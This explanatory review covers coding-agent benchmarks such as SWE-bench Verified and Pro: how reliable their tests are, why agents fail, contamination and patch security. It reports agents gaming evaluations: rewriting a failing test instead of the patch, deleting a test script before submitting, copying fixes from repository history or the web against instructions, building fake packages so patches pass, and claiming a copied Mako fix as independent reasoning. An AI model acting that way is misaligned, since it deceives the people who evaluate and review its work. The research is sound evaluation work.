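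The problem is more serious on larger tasks. On 242 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure cut the resolve rate from 61.2% to 17.4%, which would make about 72% of the passing patches wrong. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller average drop, 16.5 points, on a different sample of 150 Pro tasks. Larger changes give an agent more chances to make mistakes, but also more chances to differ harmlessly from the reference patch, so the 72% figure is hard to interpret without people checking a sample of the counterexamples.

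In another experiment, Opus 4.8 received the correct formal specification along with the issue and passed the tests on about 95% of the tasks. Also requiring a proof and a matching patch lowered the average by only 0.9 points. With a specification in structured English, the model passed the tests on 97.8% of the tasks, but only 80.0% survived when Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples. They conclude that a specification has to be formal to close the gap. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the patches in the first group were checked by a proof and a judge, while those in the second were checked by the counterexample search.

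Agents don't get a correct formal specification in ordinary work, and Opus 4.8 gained nothing from writing its own. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other language models, and most of those that failed left out part of the behaviour the issue required. A patch proved correct against an incomplete specification can still be wrong, just like a patch that passes incomplete tests.

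### Why the estimates differ

These are the main results for Verified, with each share calculated from the patches that had passed the original tests:

| Check | Agents | Passing patches | Share counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests (Wang and colleagues) | Three | 877 | 7.8% |
| New tests with strict filtering (Li and colleagues) | Top 10 | About 3,850 | 8.5% |
| PatchDiff and human inspection (Wang and colleagues) | Three | 877 | About 11% |
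| SWE-ABS (Yu and colleagues) | Top 30 | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Counterexample search (Ma and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 425 | 31.5% |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they are based on different patches and different definitions of a wrong patch. But they are easier to reconcile than they look.

Part of the spread comes from how hard the researchers searched for errors. TRAE's patches were of the same quality in both studies that examined them, but one set of tests rejected 32 and the other rejected 83. Ma and colleagues went further by searching for a flaw in each patch separately, whereas the tests from Li and colleagues and from SWE-ABS have to work for every agent. Even a thorough search finds only some of the errors. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost and their own method on the same patches, UTBoost rejected 129 and their method rejected 329, but only 14 patches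 failed both.

How a study treats unclear cases matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues count a patch as wrong only if a person is sure that it is. If all their uncertain cases are counted as wrong too, their estimate rises from 11% to about 31%, close to the figure from Ma and colleagues. That match may be a coincidence, since the agents were different and Opus 4.8 passed many more tasks. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from patches that behave differently from the reference patch in situations not described in the issue.

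For the agents that Wang and colleagues studied, a cautious estimate supported by human judgment is that about one in ten passing patches is wrong. One in five is plausible for the leading agents of 2025, but that estimate relies more on the reference patch as the standard of correctness. The evidence for 30% or more is weaker, at least if "wrong" means that the patch doesn't do what the issue asked. None of these studies includes Claude Opus 5, so the share of its passing patches that are wrong could be lower or higher than any of these figures.

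## When a patch fails the tests, is the agent or the test at fault?

Usually the agent is at fault, but the tests also reject many correct patches. The best counts for SWE-bench Verified, which cover agents from 2025, suggest that between a sixth and a third of failed patches resolved the issue as described. The share is probably higher for newer agents, because faulty tests are concentrated among the tasks that strong agents still fail.

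### What agents get wrong

The most useful count comes from Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*. They picked 100 random tasks from Verified and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three attempts at each. All three models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers little more than a command line. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Three researchers studied the failures and gave each one a single label, for the earliest mistake that decided the outcome:

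| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Missed some of the code that needed changing | 17 | 7% |
| Chose a bad fix or left it incomplete | 90 | 37% |
| Misused a tool | 4 | 2% |
| Broke another feature or ran code at the wrong moment | 21 | 9% |
| Nothing: the tests rejected a correct patch | 40 | 16% |

Incomplete fixes were the most common problem in the largest group. One issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, was a request for a way to save tables with several header rows. Claude's patch saved them correctly, but Astropy crashed when it read them back, because the reading code still started reading data at the old line.

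In 27 of the 71 misunderstandings, the agent followed a misleading hint in the issue or an old comment in the code. In others it lacked background knowledge, such as the rules that web servers follow. When agents missed a place in the code that needed a change, they had usually found the main one. For example, one Django issue called for a new option on every type of database constraint. The agents added it to the core types but overlooked one in a separate directory for PostgreSQL databases.

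Tool errors were rare but could lead an agent to abandon a correct fix. GPT-5 worked out the right fix for a scikit-learn bug, then tried to insert it with a text-replacement command that changed nothing and reported no error. When its test kept failing, the model attributed the failure to the fix itself and switched to a worse one.

The 243 failures come from far fewer tasks. Gemini failed 24 tasks in all three attempts, which accounts for 72 of its 82 failures. A single hard task can add nine failures to one row of the table, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

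Weaker models have more trouble finding the right code. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model identified the first stage at which each unresolved SWE-bench run went wrong. The small model Nemotron-3 30B first went wrong by choosing the wrong file in more than half of its failures. When the much larger Nemotron-3 550B failed, it had usually found the right lines but written a faulty patch. Finding the code also gets harder as the software grows. In *LoLBench* (2026), 28 agents worked on long proposals for large systems, and finding the code was the largest source of failure for 19 of them.

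Mechanical errors seem to have declined quickly. In 2025, Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify failures on SWE-bench Pro, and it attributed 38.8% of Gemini 2.5's failures to tool errors and 30.5% to syntax errors. Newer models may not be the only reason for the decline, since Jiang and colleagues used a different benchmark and a simpler scaffold than Deng and colleagues did.

### Loops and early exits

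Some agents fail because they cannot tell whether they are making progress. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 Verified issues that at least one of three tools had failed to resolve. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Four people labelled the errors, sometimes giving an issue more than one label, and found 342 errors in total.

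Agentless, a tool that follows a fixed sequence of steps, most often failed by looking in the wrong part of the code. The other two tools were agents that could test and revise their work, and in about half of their failed issues they made an error while doing so. They repeatedly edited the same lines, misread test output, or switched to an unrelated approach. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds and 80% of its failed runs within 54. In one Django task, an agent whose patch had failed the agent's own test rewrote the test instead of the patch.

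Agents can also stop too soon. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes an agent that was fixing a scikit-learn function for data with very uneven categories. The agent overlooked errors that were still appearing, deleted its test script and submitted the patch.

Liu and colleagues helped with some of these problems by adding a reviewing agent, also running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that checked the first agent's plans and stepped in when it got stuck. The two agents resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve alone. OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and no reviewer resolved only seven.

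Agents that work with a user can also fail by forgetting what the user said earlier. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label the causes of 287 failed runs in which a simulated user revealed the requirements over several turns. Coding errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% of the labels were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so the benchmark was probably to blame.

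### Correct patches that fail

Jiang and colleagues counted a rejected patch as correct only if several reviewers agreed that it resolved the issue and matched the intent of the reference patch. One of the 40 cases concerned the options that Django passes on when it restarts Python. Gemini's patch passed "-X" and "utf8" as separate items, while the reference patch joined them as "-Xutf8". Python accepts both forms, but the test required the joined one.

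The researchers gave the models hints to check that missing information had caused such failures. One Django issue reported a crash with a TypeError, but the hidden test also required the patch to handle a ValueError. After a general warning that hidden tests often go beyond the issue, all three models wrote patches that handled both errors and passed.

OpenAI looked for these problems on a larger scale in its February 2026 audit of Verified. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

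0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4% of Verified

The second figure is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 26, they checked for features not described in the issue. The remaining seven had other problems.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of Pro began with an automated filter. It examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 of them. Two separate reviews followed:

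1. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a missing detail was obvious from the project's conventions. A researcher then made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken.
2. Five engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis. They classified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

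Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both could have missed faults in them. OpenAI sums up the results as about 30% and describes four main flaws. The first two examples below come from its audit of Verified, where it found the same flaws but gave them different names.

| Flaw | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions | False fail |
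| Underspecified instructions | The issue describes one bug in a SymPy function, but the tests also cover two others that the same pull request fixed | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | A cache that never stores anything passes | False pass |
| Misleading instructions | A task from Open Library calls for one space, but the test expects two | False fail |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July and did not name a replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

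### Regrading old failures with looser tests

An auditor's opinion that a test looks too strict doesn't show that the test ever rejected a correct patch. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu regraded failed patches with looser tests.

In the first step, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's instructions and tests and rated from 1 to 4 how far the tests went beyond the instructions. A task counted as suspect if both models gave it at least a 3. On tasks where earlier evidence indicated whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%).

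One flagged Django issue is about a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the issue. A patch that stops the crash and returns what the user typed would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 failed patches for 108 of the flagged Verified tasks from the 30 highest-scoring submissions, choosing only patches that had passed all the pass-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the other tests to remove requirements that the issue left open. Each new version still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the rewritten tests.

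Easier tests will let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, they told the model to loosen a requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. The looser tests let through 29% of the 417 patches that had failed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of those, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a case closely related to the issue. Loosening a sound test therefore lets wrong patches through too, though much less often.

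In the second control, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't see the judges' explanations and could leave the tests alone. It left all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged, so no patches passed. It loosened the tests in 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, where 49% of the patches then passed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had also been one of the judges and was partly repeating its earlier judgments.

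Passing a looser test doesn't prove a patch is correct either, and Aggarwal and Hu treat their totals as upper limits. If all 1,331 patches were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 resolved tasks. The 30 submissions failed 3,838 times in total, so about 35% of those failures would be due to the tests.

That is about twice the 16% that Jiang and colleagues found by hand. A difference in agents doesn't explain the gap, because both studies include Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, and 49 of that submission's 129 failed patches (38%) passed the looser tests.

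Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as correct. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, used to store its data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. An issue called for following a standard that puts such data in "~/.local/share". GPT-5's patch did this, and Jiang and colleagues counted it as the agent's mistake because the path suits only Linux. But the test rejected the patch because it didn't use the folder for temporary cache files, as the reference patch did, even though the issue had named "~/.local/share". None of the top 30 submissions passed the original test, but all 30 passed a looser one.

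Another of Jiang and colleagues' examples is also doubtful. When scikit-learn plots a classifier's hits against its false alarms, it needs a threshold above every score so that the curve starts at zero. The issue suggested capping this threshold at 1, and Gemini did so where it could. Jiang and colleagues object that the curve might then start in the wrong place and prefer the reference patch, which uses infinity. But in the Gemini code they print, the threshold is always above the highest score. Their figure of 16% may therefore be too low, while 35% is probably too high.

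### Why earlier estimates were lower

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 faulty. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 gives about 30 faulty tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved.

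METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) assumes that SWE-bench Verified's tests never fail a correct patch. The small check mentioned earlier found only one such failure in 27 issues.

These figures look less contradictory next to the tasks behind them:

| Study | Tasks examined | Share with a problem | Estimate for all of Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 27 issues | 4% | None |
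| Brand and Denain | 40 that five top submissions all failed | 35% | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 59% | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 23% | 23% |

In Aggarwal and Hu's results, the share of tasks flagged depends heavily on which tasks are judged. Their judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. OpenAI's 59% comes from difficult tasks and would be far too high for Verified as a whole.

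Selection doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, while the top of Brand and Denain's range implies only about 50 in the entire benchmark. Their method assumes that a task is sound if most submissions solved it. OpenAI's sample included tasks that o3 had solved in some of its 64 runs, so OpenAI could find tests that accept some correct patches and reject others.

METR's sample of 27 issues is too small to rule out a much higher rate. If the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. METR was also interested in whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and a maintainer might reject working code for other reasons. So a patch that OpenAI would call wrongly rejected could support METR's assumption.

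OpenAI's minimum of 16% is the most reliable figure for Verified as a whole, because engineers checked each task it counts and it doesn't depend on assumptions about the rest.

### How a model scored 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken

If agents could never pass a broken task, the highest possible score on the public part of Pro would be 72.6% by the agent-assisted count, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best score OpenAI reports is 80.3%, which means 587 tasks passed and 144 failed. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed many others:

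| Review | Broken tasks | Failures available | Broken tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 200 | 144 | 56 |
| Engineers | 249 | 144 | 105 |

The real numbers are probably higher, because these assume that the model solved all 482 tasks the engineers counted as sound. If it failed 10% of those, it passed about 153 of the 249 broken tasks.

Some broken tasks are easier than they should be because their tests have low coverage. For 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), this was the engineers' most common complaint, and the agent-assisted review put 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the same category. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agent-assisted count.

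A strict test doesn't stop every agent either. The top 30 Verified submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges had flagged, and 88% of the others. As suggested earlier for Claude Opus 5 on Verified, an agent may infer the missing detail or have seen the original fix in training. It may also guess right or find the fix while working.

Some of the labels may be wrong, too. The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, and people can disagree about which details a competent programmer should infer.

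Scores also depend on the set-up. The best public score on Scale AI's leaderboard is 61.5%, which leaves about 281 failures. That is more than either count of broken tasks, so an agent could fail every broken task and still get that score.

OpenAI's 30% combines tasks that are too hard with tasks that are too easy, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the highest possible score.

### What has replaced Verified and Pro

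One response has been to repair Pro. Scale AI revised it, and a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, 75 of those revisions dealt with overly narrow tests.

In June 2026, before OpenAI's retraction, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that some models had been copying solutions to Pro tasks from the projects' histories. The switch raised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold from 65 to 76 points on the index, above Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

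DeepSWE's authors wrote its 113 tasks from scratch instead of taking them from old pull requests. Epoch AI explains that programmers also wrote a separate checking program for each task, which looks at how the software behaves and not at how the agent built it. This should reduce false fails, and Datacurve has published a comparison that supports the idea. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge the patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the results, apparently as shares of all attempts:

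| Benchmark | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the results depend on the judge. But the random sample avoids the selection problem in OpenAI's audit of Verified. The figures suggest that false fails were more common than false passes on Pro.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that Cognition's FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in the index in October, followed by an updated version in November. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential check, and otherwise between 70% and 100%, depending on how many less important checks it passes. A language model helps apply the criteria, so its mistakes can also cause acceptable patches to fail. Cognition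 has not released the 132 tasks, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers but also prevents outsiders from auditing the benchmark as OpenAI audited Verified and Pro.

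## Did the agent work out the fix or already have it?

Agents do both, and a benchmark score doesn't show which. The benchmark issues are old, so the fixes were usually online before the agent started. In one 2026 study, an agent had looked up the fix in most of the runs that passed. It could have resolved many of those issues anyway, but its score fell by 14 percentage points when it could no longer look up fixes.

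The difference matters to anyone who plans to use an agent on private code. If a company's billing program has a bug that nobody has fixed, the agent has no existing fix to find or remember, so a score that depends on known fixes is a poor guide to how well it will do.

An agent can come by an existing fix in four ways:

| Source of the fix | How researchers detect it |
|---|---|
| The issue text | They compare the text with the reference patch |
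| The repository's history, or an installed copy of the software | They check the agent's log, or remove the source and see whether the score falls |
| The web | The same |
| The model's training data | They look for copied details that the task never mentioned, or disguise the code and see whether the score falls |

Only the last of these is contamination in the strict sense.

### Fixes in the issue text

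In 2024, SWE-bench+ examined the issues that GPT-4 had resolved in the SWE-agent scaffold, which led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. It attributed 32.67% of the successes to leaked solutions, because the issue report or the comments below it contained the fix.

That figure is probably too high, because agents weren't supposed to see the comments. SWE-bench stores them separately from the issue text, and its leaderboard rules forbid agents to use them. OpenAI also describes the model as receiving only the issue text and the repository. But in one of the study's examples, from SymPy, the issue text itself contains the solution.

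Leaked solutions seem to be a small problem on SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues recorded them as the main defect in 22 of the 731 public tasks, and their engineers rejected 26 other warnings about leaks. In one of the leaky tasks, the instructions specified which block of code to change in the email program Tutanota. The revised instructions describe only how the program should report the error.

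Real bug reports sometimes suggest a fix too, and an agent that follows a good suggestion is doing its job. Such a success is more likely to carry over to private code than one that depends on copying the fix from the project's later history.

### Fixes in the repository and online

A benchmark that resets a project to its state before a fix must also remove the later history, or the agent can read the fix there. VentureBeat reports that the packaged environments for SWE-bench Pro included the full history.

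In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents used such openings. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read the logs of 731 runs on Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that Opus had found the fix online in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

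Cursor then removed the history, blocked internet access except for software package downloads, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The result is more credible because Composer 2.5, which fell the most, is Cursor's own model.

The drop for Opus is much smaller than the number of retrieved fixes:

- Passes with open access: 0.871 × 731 ≈ 637
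- Passes that used a retrieved fix: 0.63 × 637 ≈ 401
- Passes with access closed: 0.730 × 731 ≈ 534

The agent lost about 103 of the 401 passes, roughly a quarter. It could apparently resolve most of the other issues without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with another leading model. That model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) after the researchers blocked the site.

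Not all models behaved this way. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on Pro in Cursor's test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, OpenAI's models lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points, compared with 9.1 for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. According to a summary of a 2026 conference talk, published by AI Engineer, Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from the history in 25% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 18%, Gemini models in about 1% and GPT models in none.

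The 25% for Opus 4.6 can be consistent with its tiny drop in Cursor's test, because an attempt can fail or concern an issue that the agent could have resolved anyway. Jain reports that instructions also make a difference, as attempts became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

An agent can sometimes tell from its environment that a fix already exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a program for processing data, using the copy already on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

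An installed copy of a library can also contain the fix. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from Endor Labs' security leaderboard that involved Mako, a library for producing web pages. Opus 4.8 found a fixed version of Mako in the test environment and copied the relevant function character for character, including a comment with an issue number. It wrote that the installed version "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but its log contains no earlier draft. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence of where a fix came from.

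SWE-bench now strips later history from its environments, and Epoch AI does the same in its own runs. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because agents were copying from histories.

That index now uses the unpublished FrontierCode tasks and gives agents internet access, since programmers normally have it. An attempt scores zero if a scanner or a language-model judge detects that the agent looked up the project's own fix. The rule for the index's command-line tasks is similar, but an agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out still gets credit.

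Dan and colleagues blocked all network access except the connection to the model. Claude Opus 5 still resolved 99.4% of the repaired Pro tasks, so online retrieval can't explain that score. With the network open, it had downloaded the project's repository in only 25 of 642 runs. Closing the network led to another kind of cheating, in which a few agents that couldn't download a required package built a fake one. Their patches passed in the agents' own environments but failed in a clean one.

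### What models remember

Even with the network blocked, a model may still know a fix from its training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark's fixes are older than the models they tested.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 resolved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter appeared in Django around version 4.1.

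OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference patch, so a second model checked the strongest results to make sure that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added by a Django fix after seeing one phrase from the issue.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the new pattern that Django uses to check usernames.
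- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that an Astropy fix had changed, and quoted a comment and several lines of code from it.

The Astropy example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. The fix deleted the lines that Opus quoted, so the model may have remembered the old code rather than the fix. The examples show that recall happens, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks they represent. It found fewer and milder cases on Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

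Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for recall by giving models too little information to solve the task. In their first test, a model saw the issue and the project's name but none of the code, and had to name a file that the fix changed. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Where the issues came from | o3, all issues | o3, issues that don't mention a file path |
|---|---|---|
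| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. The text gives slightly different figures for the last two groups, including a maximum of 53% for other projects, but o3 did much better on Verified in both versions. In the charts, newer issues from the same projects were nearly as hard for o3 as issues from other projects, so general familiarity with Django or SymPy can't explain the whole gap.

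In the second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the reference code. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

The third test gave models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues report no comparison with newer issues for this test, so some matches could be short, predictable pieces of code.

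In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) tried the first test on two Claude Sonnet models. Given only the issue text, the models named every changed file for 63% to 65% of the issues in Verified, but for only 8% to 19% in other collections. Naming every file would be harder in the other collections if their fixes change more files. When the models had to name just one of the changed files, they succeeded for 71% to 73% of the issues in Verified and 30% to 45% elsewhere.

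The researchers also repeated the test after giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of the project's files. The model then named at least one correct file for 84% of the issues in Verified and 87% of the January 2025 issues in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. So part of what the model remembered was probably how the projects in Verified organize their files, which is much less useful than remembering the fix.

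### What counts as proof

A patch that resembles the original fix doesn't prove that the agent recalled that fix. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in software that runs across several machines, reports 53 passing patches that closely resembled the original fix. Forty-seven came from six bugs that had few possible repairs, so agents working independently would tend to arrive at the same one.

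Compagna looked for details that an agent couldn't have worked out. The most telling were long comments copied word for word, unusual phrases, typos and the names of settings. Some patches included CVE numbers that weren't in the task and can't be deduced from the code. A matching one-line check is weaker evidence, because two programmers may well write the same one. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the agent reproduced the original comment about the security limits on which file types a browser may display.

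The audit confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the leaderboard. Of these, 137 were recall from training and six involved installed copies. In the other 39, the agent used the repository's history or the web. The word "cheating" is fair when the agent went looking for a fix, since the instructions prohibited it. It applies less clearly to recall, because a model may not be able to tell when it is remembering a fix.

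Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code accounted for 28 of the cases. After the re-evaluation, its security score fell from 23.5% to 14.5% and its functional score from 80.7% to 73.7%. But Endor Labs had also changed how it scored security. The old method counted failed tests and could accept a patch that failed the security test if the total number of failures stayed within a set limit. The new method checks the relevant tests.

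Compagna says that cheating accounts for most of the changes on the leaderboard, but doesn't separate the effects of cheating and scoring for this model. The scoring must also matter, because GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 4.5 points in the same re-evaluation, and disqualifying recalled fixes can only lower a score.

This kind of audit can detect recall only when it leaves traces. If a model remembers the idea of a fix and writes it in its own way, the patch looks like original work. The same limit applies to a check on the SWE-bench website, where a developer compared submitted patches with the reference patches. On average, 6.7% of a submission's patches for Verified matched exactly, and no valid submission exceeded 13%, which rules out wholesale copying. But the comparison ignored comments, where Compagna found some of the best evidence.

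Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that early scores near zero show that models don't memorize the answers. This is reasonable for the models of 2023, which had probably seen much of the same public code. Later models seem to remember more. In Liang and colleagues' third test, the share of tasks with an exact match rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) tested more recent models by having agents rebuild public software from a specification and measuring what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. That share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. It did not exceed half on any task for eight other models, so the tasks alone can't explain the overlap.

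*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorization and left the suspect tasks out of its headline results.

### Scores on disguised, new and private code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in Verified to estimate how much memory adds to a score. They renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reordered and rewrote some of the code and reworded the issues, but kept the bugs and tests the same.

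Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. The largest drop was on 300 issues chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage, so it overstates the effect on Verified as a whole. New names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two points.

Odd names could make the code harder to understand, whether or not the reader had seen it before. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but the test was small. The model resolved only 19 issues, and if its score had dropped by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have resolved four or five fewer.

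Results on new and private code give another indication of the size of the drop:

| Comparison | Model | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, original and disguised (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Verified and newer issues (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 17.3% |
| Pro, public tasks and start-ups' private code (Scale AI) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |

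Only the first row compares results on the same issues, so it is the best guide to the effect of memory. The newer issues may simply be harder. The disguise accounts for 11.2 points of the 29.5-point gap between Verified and the newer issues, although it may not have removed every familiar clue. The ten-point drop on private code could reflect harder tasks as well as contamination.

Unfamiliar code also takes more work. On the disguised projects, the models read more than twice as much text, and most of the extra steps were spent navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch. A company that tries an agent on its own code can expect some of this extra work even when the agent succeeds.

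### When a known fix helps

Compagna concedes that using remembered knowledge isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary work, since human developers do it too. Jain similarly says that some evaluations should allow access to the internet and a project's history, because real programmers use them.

If a company runs an old version of an open-source library and hits a bug that its maintainers fixed two years ago, it makes sense to find that fix and adapt it. An agent that can recall the fix saves time, and the fix has already been through the project's review. Knowledge of Django also helps with a private website built on Django, even if the bug is in the company's own code.

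The fix still has to suit the version the company runs, and the reviewer needs to know where it came from. If an agent presents a copied fix as its own reasoning, as Opus 4.8 did with Mako, the reviewer may not think to compare it with the original. If a bug exists only in the company's code, the agent can't recall or look up the fix, so the relevant scores are those from sealed runs and unpublished tasks.

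## How often does an ordinary issue fix introduce a vulnerability?

Ordinary issue fixes rarely introduce vulnerabilities that automated tools can detect. In the main study of the question, four agents each added a confirmed vulnerability in roughly one to five of every 1,000 issues they attempted. Most issues have nothing to do with security, so most fixes give an agent little opportunity to introduce a vulnerability. But the tools miss whole classes of flaws, so the true rate is probably higher. The agents also ran on models that are now old.

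*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) examined patches for issues from the original SWE-bench. Those issues were not chosen for their relevance to security, so they are a better guide to everyday work than the Endor Labs tasks. A later revision of the paper added two more systems and a manual check that lowered the main counts.

### From warnings to confirmed vulnerabilities

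The latest version of the study looks for weaknesses that a patch adds to the code, in four steps:

1. The researchers save every file the patch changes, as it was before the patch and as it is afterwards.
2. They run three static analysis tools on both versions and keep only the new warnings. Bandit looks for risky constructions in Python code, Semgrep compares code with a collection of patterns, and CodeQL traces how data moves through a program.
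3. They keep a warning only if at least two of the tools report the vulnerability in the same file.
4. One of the authors inspects what is left and removes false alarms, as well as findings in tests, scratch files and scripts written only to reproduce the bug.

The third step, a vote in which two tools must agree on a warning, removes most of the warnings. Patches by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, produced 1,440 new warnings, of which 185 passed the vote and 135 also passed the inspection. The developers' own patches for the same issues produced nearly as many (1,398), but only 17 passed the vote and 12 the inspection. The gap between the model and the developers therefore depends heavily on the vote.

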